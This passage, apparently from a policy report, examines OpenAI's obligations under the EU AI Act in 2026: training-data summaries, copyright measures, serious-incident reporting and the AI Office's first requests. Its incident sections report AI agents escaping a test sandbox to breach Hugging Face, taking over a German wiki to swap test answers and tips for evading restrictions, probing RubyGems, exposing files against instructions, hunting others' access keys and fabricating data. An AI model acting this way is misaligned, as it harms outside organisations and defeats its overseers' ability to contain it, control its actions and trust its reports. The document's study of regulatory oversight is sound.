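The summaries for the three models are nearly identical apart from the dates, the models that produced synthetic data, and the size range given for video. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI moved the start date of the crawled data back to March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Someone else must have collected the oldest pages, but OpenAI again lists GPTBot as the only crawler.

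### The Dublin assessment

Blankvoort and colleagues developed the AI Accountability Lab's method, which assesses a summary with 242 checks. These cover each part of the template and the document as a whole, including how easy it is to find. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Those on accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether people such as copyright holders could act on the information. The Lab worked from published documents, so it could not verify what OpenAI had used for training.

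The June version of the GPT-5.5 summary received 67.59% for transparency, a C+, and 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. It scored 92.73% for transparency on synthetic and other data. For usefulness, it scored only 7.69% on public datasets and 24.1% on crawled data, mainly because it left out the names of datasets and domains. The Lab also marked the summary down because it had found it only on a general help page.

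In AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of results, all six scored OpenAI summaries have the same two grades. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has C and D+. Much smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, received A grades, so the template can be completed well. The vagueness about websites is common across the industry. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed 38 summaries and found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled.

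The Lab also found no summary for four OpenAI models that it believes need one: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-OSS and the video model Sora 2. It calls this analysis preliminary. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if Luna is Sol's base model. Under the Commission's rules, models can share a summary if the content is identical, but the provider must state which models the summary covers. GPT-5 is on neither the Lab's list of published summaries nor its list of missing ones.

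### Customer documentation and copyright

Companies that build on OpenAI's models can request documentation through an "EU AI Act Reporting Form", linked from OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act*. OpenAI uses this form to handle its duty to inform downstream developers. It does not say on the page what the documentation contains, and it reminds customers that they are responsible for their own compliance.

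The same form takes complaints about OpenAI's compliance with the Code's Copyright chapter. OpenAI says it will acknowledge and review each report but sets no deadline for a decision.

OpenAI does not have to publish its copyright policy, but it describes some of its measures in the training-content summaries. GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not collect from a website, and OpenAI says the crawler is not designed to get around paywalls or read password-protected pages. For datasets compiled by others, OpenAI takes steps to apply the robots.txt instructions for GPTBot where they are available. This gives website owners some control but does little for authors whose work appears on other people's sites. The Lab criticised OpenAI for not explaining how it updates such datasets to reflect later opt-outs.

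OpenAI also uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when it decides which sites to exclude. The Code's corresponding commitment covers sites that courts or public authorities in the EU and the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent infringers. OpenAI does not mention checking any European source, though a site could be on a European list and not the American one. In August 2026, the Commission asked about copyright compliance, among other subjects, in its first formal requests to leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

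## Incident reports and the AI Office's first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission needed OpenAI's consent to inspect its models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for cybersecurity work. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed and welcomed the offer at a press briefing, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Talks were under way, but the Commission had not decided who would use the model. Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department as candidates, but gave no details of how they would keep the access secure.

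The offer made OpenAI look cooperative next to Anthropic. After four or five meetings about Anthropic's Mythos model, Regnier could not say whether the Commission would get access to it. OpenAI chose which model to offer and when, but it has less freedom over incident reports because the Act requires them "without undue delay".

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

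- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hack is on the list only if it leads to one of these harms. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

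The Code covers cybersecurity breaches expressly. It sets a deadline for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
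| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

TNW also identifies a gap in these rules. If a model does something nobody intended but causes no concrete harm, no deadline clearly applies. Two of the three OpenAI incidents that drew the Commission's attention in 2026 may fall into this gap.

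### Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

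OpenAI also reported this incident to the AI Office. Euractiv had covered the report by 26 August, but the date OpenAI submitted it is not public. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the report was due no later than 26 July, because OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July.

The second incident happened in the spring but became public only in September. OpenAI's agents, programs that work without a person guiding each step, had taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers. Over two months they left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the activity and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. According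 to TNW, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

Sources disagree on whether OpenAI filed a formal report about the wiki. At a briefing on 7 September, Regnier told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." The news agency AFP quoted him in an article about the wiki, which Deccan Chronicle published as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). TNW, citing Reuters, also took the report to be about the wiki, and added that Regnier would not say when it arrived. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

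Both versions may come from the same remarks. Euractiv relies on its own earlier article, whose headline used Regnier's phrase that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and TNW quotes the same phrase from Reuters. In the quoted remarks, Regnier does not say which incident the report covered. He could have meant the Hugging Face report, which OpenAI had certainly filed, but neither he nor OpenAI has publicly clarified this.

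On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

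The missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes it as one that the Act required, but the spokesperson reportedly said only that none had arrived. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, since the one incident it is known to have reported also appears to be the most serious. On OpenAI's account of RubyGems, there was no harm to report. Even if the researchers are right about the attempted exploitation, it is unclear whether an attempt without a known breach would have to be reported.

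### OpenAI's own disclosure rules

OpenAI had promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the wiki incident. It published one on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six further cases. In one, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) dates the earliest case to October 2025.

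Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation: OpenAI publishes a report within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation: the process takes longer. These are generally complex cases that involve third parties.

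OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it says that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If employees want a case disclosed and are overruled, they can appeal to senior leadership.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Code sets explicit deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, whereas OpenAI's framework is for public disclosure and also covers misbehaviour that harmed nobody. The framework could therefore reveal cases like the wiki that the Act may not cover, but publishing such a report would not fulfil OpenAI's duty to report a serious incident to the AI Office.

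The framework is least strict about incidents like the three above, which all involved other organisations' systems. These would probably go on the track for larger investigations, for which OpenAI has set itself no comparable deadline. This risks delays like one in Australia. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a government portal for Medicare statistics before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. The Code's system of an early first report followed by updates is meant to prevent such delays.

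### Does the duty to report cover a model in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face intrusion. The argument against a duty starts with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's test was internal, and the company said that the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. He considers this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents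 on test flights as well as commercial ones.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The models reached a real company's systems, but an accidental escape from a laboratory test does not fit that definition well.

A better argument for a duty to report is that a released model also took part. The business association DIGITAL SME points out that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available in Europe and whose provider has duties under the Act. The exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it would not cover later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only in early July, shortly before the intrusion became public. If the model was on the EU market by the time of the break-in, its secondary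 role may not help OpenAI, because the definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. If OpenAI later sells a model, the Commission can examine how the company handled risks during development. This approach is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market, because the Act defines a provider partly as a company that places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

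Even if the Act covers the test, the intrusion must meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It caused no known death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the definition does not cover it. But the models accessed a limited amount of private data, according to Fried and Sabin. If any of this was personal data, the Commission could argue that the incident breached rules protecting fundamental rights. Otherwise, the Commission would have to rely mainly on its own guidelines and on the Code, which OpenAI signed voluntarily.

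In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree with Küsters and conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. But like Küsters, they see a weakness in the law, warning that the duty may not cover future incidents. Their conclusion is more persuasive in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but only if the model was already on the market and a court would accept a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Neither is certain. If Küsters is right, OpenAI's report was voluntary under the Act, and the Commission would have difficulty fining the company for a late or missing report about a similar test.

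The same questions arise for the wiki. TNW notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents there ran on released models. Euractiv does not give OpenAI's reason for not filing a report on RubyGems, so it is unknown whether the company relies on the testing exemption, the lack of harm or something else.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab told Soares that regulators could examine whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office could then ask how OpenAI had changed its assessment of a released model after an escape, without first proving that the company should have reported the escape.

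### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

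Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. She said the Commission had been in close dialogue with some providers for months, so it had not written to all of them. OpenAI did not immediately answer when asked whether it had received a request.

The questions on safety covered these subjects:

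- Security. The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model.
- Outside evaluation. It asked how much access external evaluators get and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside.
- Monitoring. It asked how developers track the use of their models after release.

Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these requests went to developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. OpenAI had published summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 by then, but not for every model that may need one, so it may or may not have received a request.

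The link to the summer's incidents became clearer on 9 October, when Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she confirmed that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She did not name any company in the speech.

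According to Constantin, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was investigating both after their agents hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. It is unclear whether the AI Office sent the request to OpenAI in the August round or later. Constantin had not independently verified the report, and Virkkunen's public statements confirm that requests were sent but not who received them.

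Fischer and Presta give a slightly different account, in which OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack, and the AI Office found that disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Constantin refers to documents that the companies had volunteered, which may not be the incident report. The difference matters because an inadequate incident report could itself breach the Act, while insufficient voluntary documents would only give the AI Office a reason to ask for more.

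### From a request to a finding

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that Article 91 of the Act gives the AI Office a power to demand documents that is separate from its other powers. The AI Office can use this power simply to check whether a provider complies, so a request for information is not an accusation. Its reported view that OpenAI's documents were insufficient is therefore a judgment about the evidence, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law or one of the preliminary findings that must precede a fine.

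If a provider leaves a formal request unanswered, the Commission can send a second one before it imposes a fine, according to Euractiv. OpenAI's answers are not public. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described the Hugging Face matter as an investigation and said it was unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the hack. In September, the Commission was also talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their methods for aligning and controlling models, a spokesperson told Euractiv.

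How far the AI Office can take these cases depends partly on its staff and expertise. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the office had the legal powers it needed but that the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. According to Mätzler, the office has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as well as channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers. These channels could matter in cases like OpenAI's, since outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

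Regnier spoke of "the company", and the press accounts refer to OpenAI without specifying a legal entity. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland as the provider, so the Irish company has the duty to report serious incidents, and a formal request about that duty should be addressed to it. The public accounts do not show who signed the Hugging Face report, who received the AI Office's questions, or whether the Irish board discussed either.
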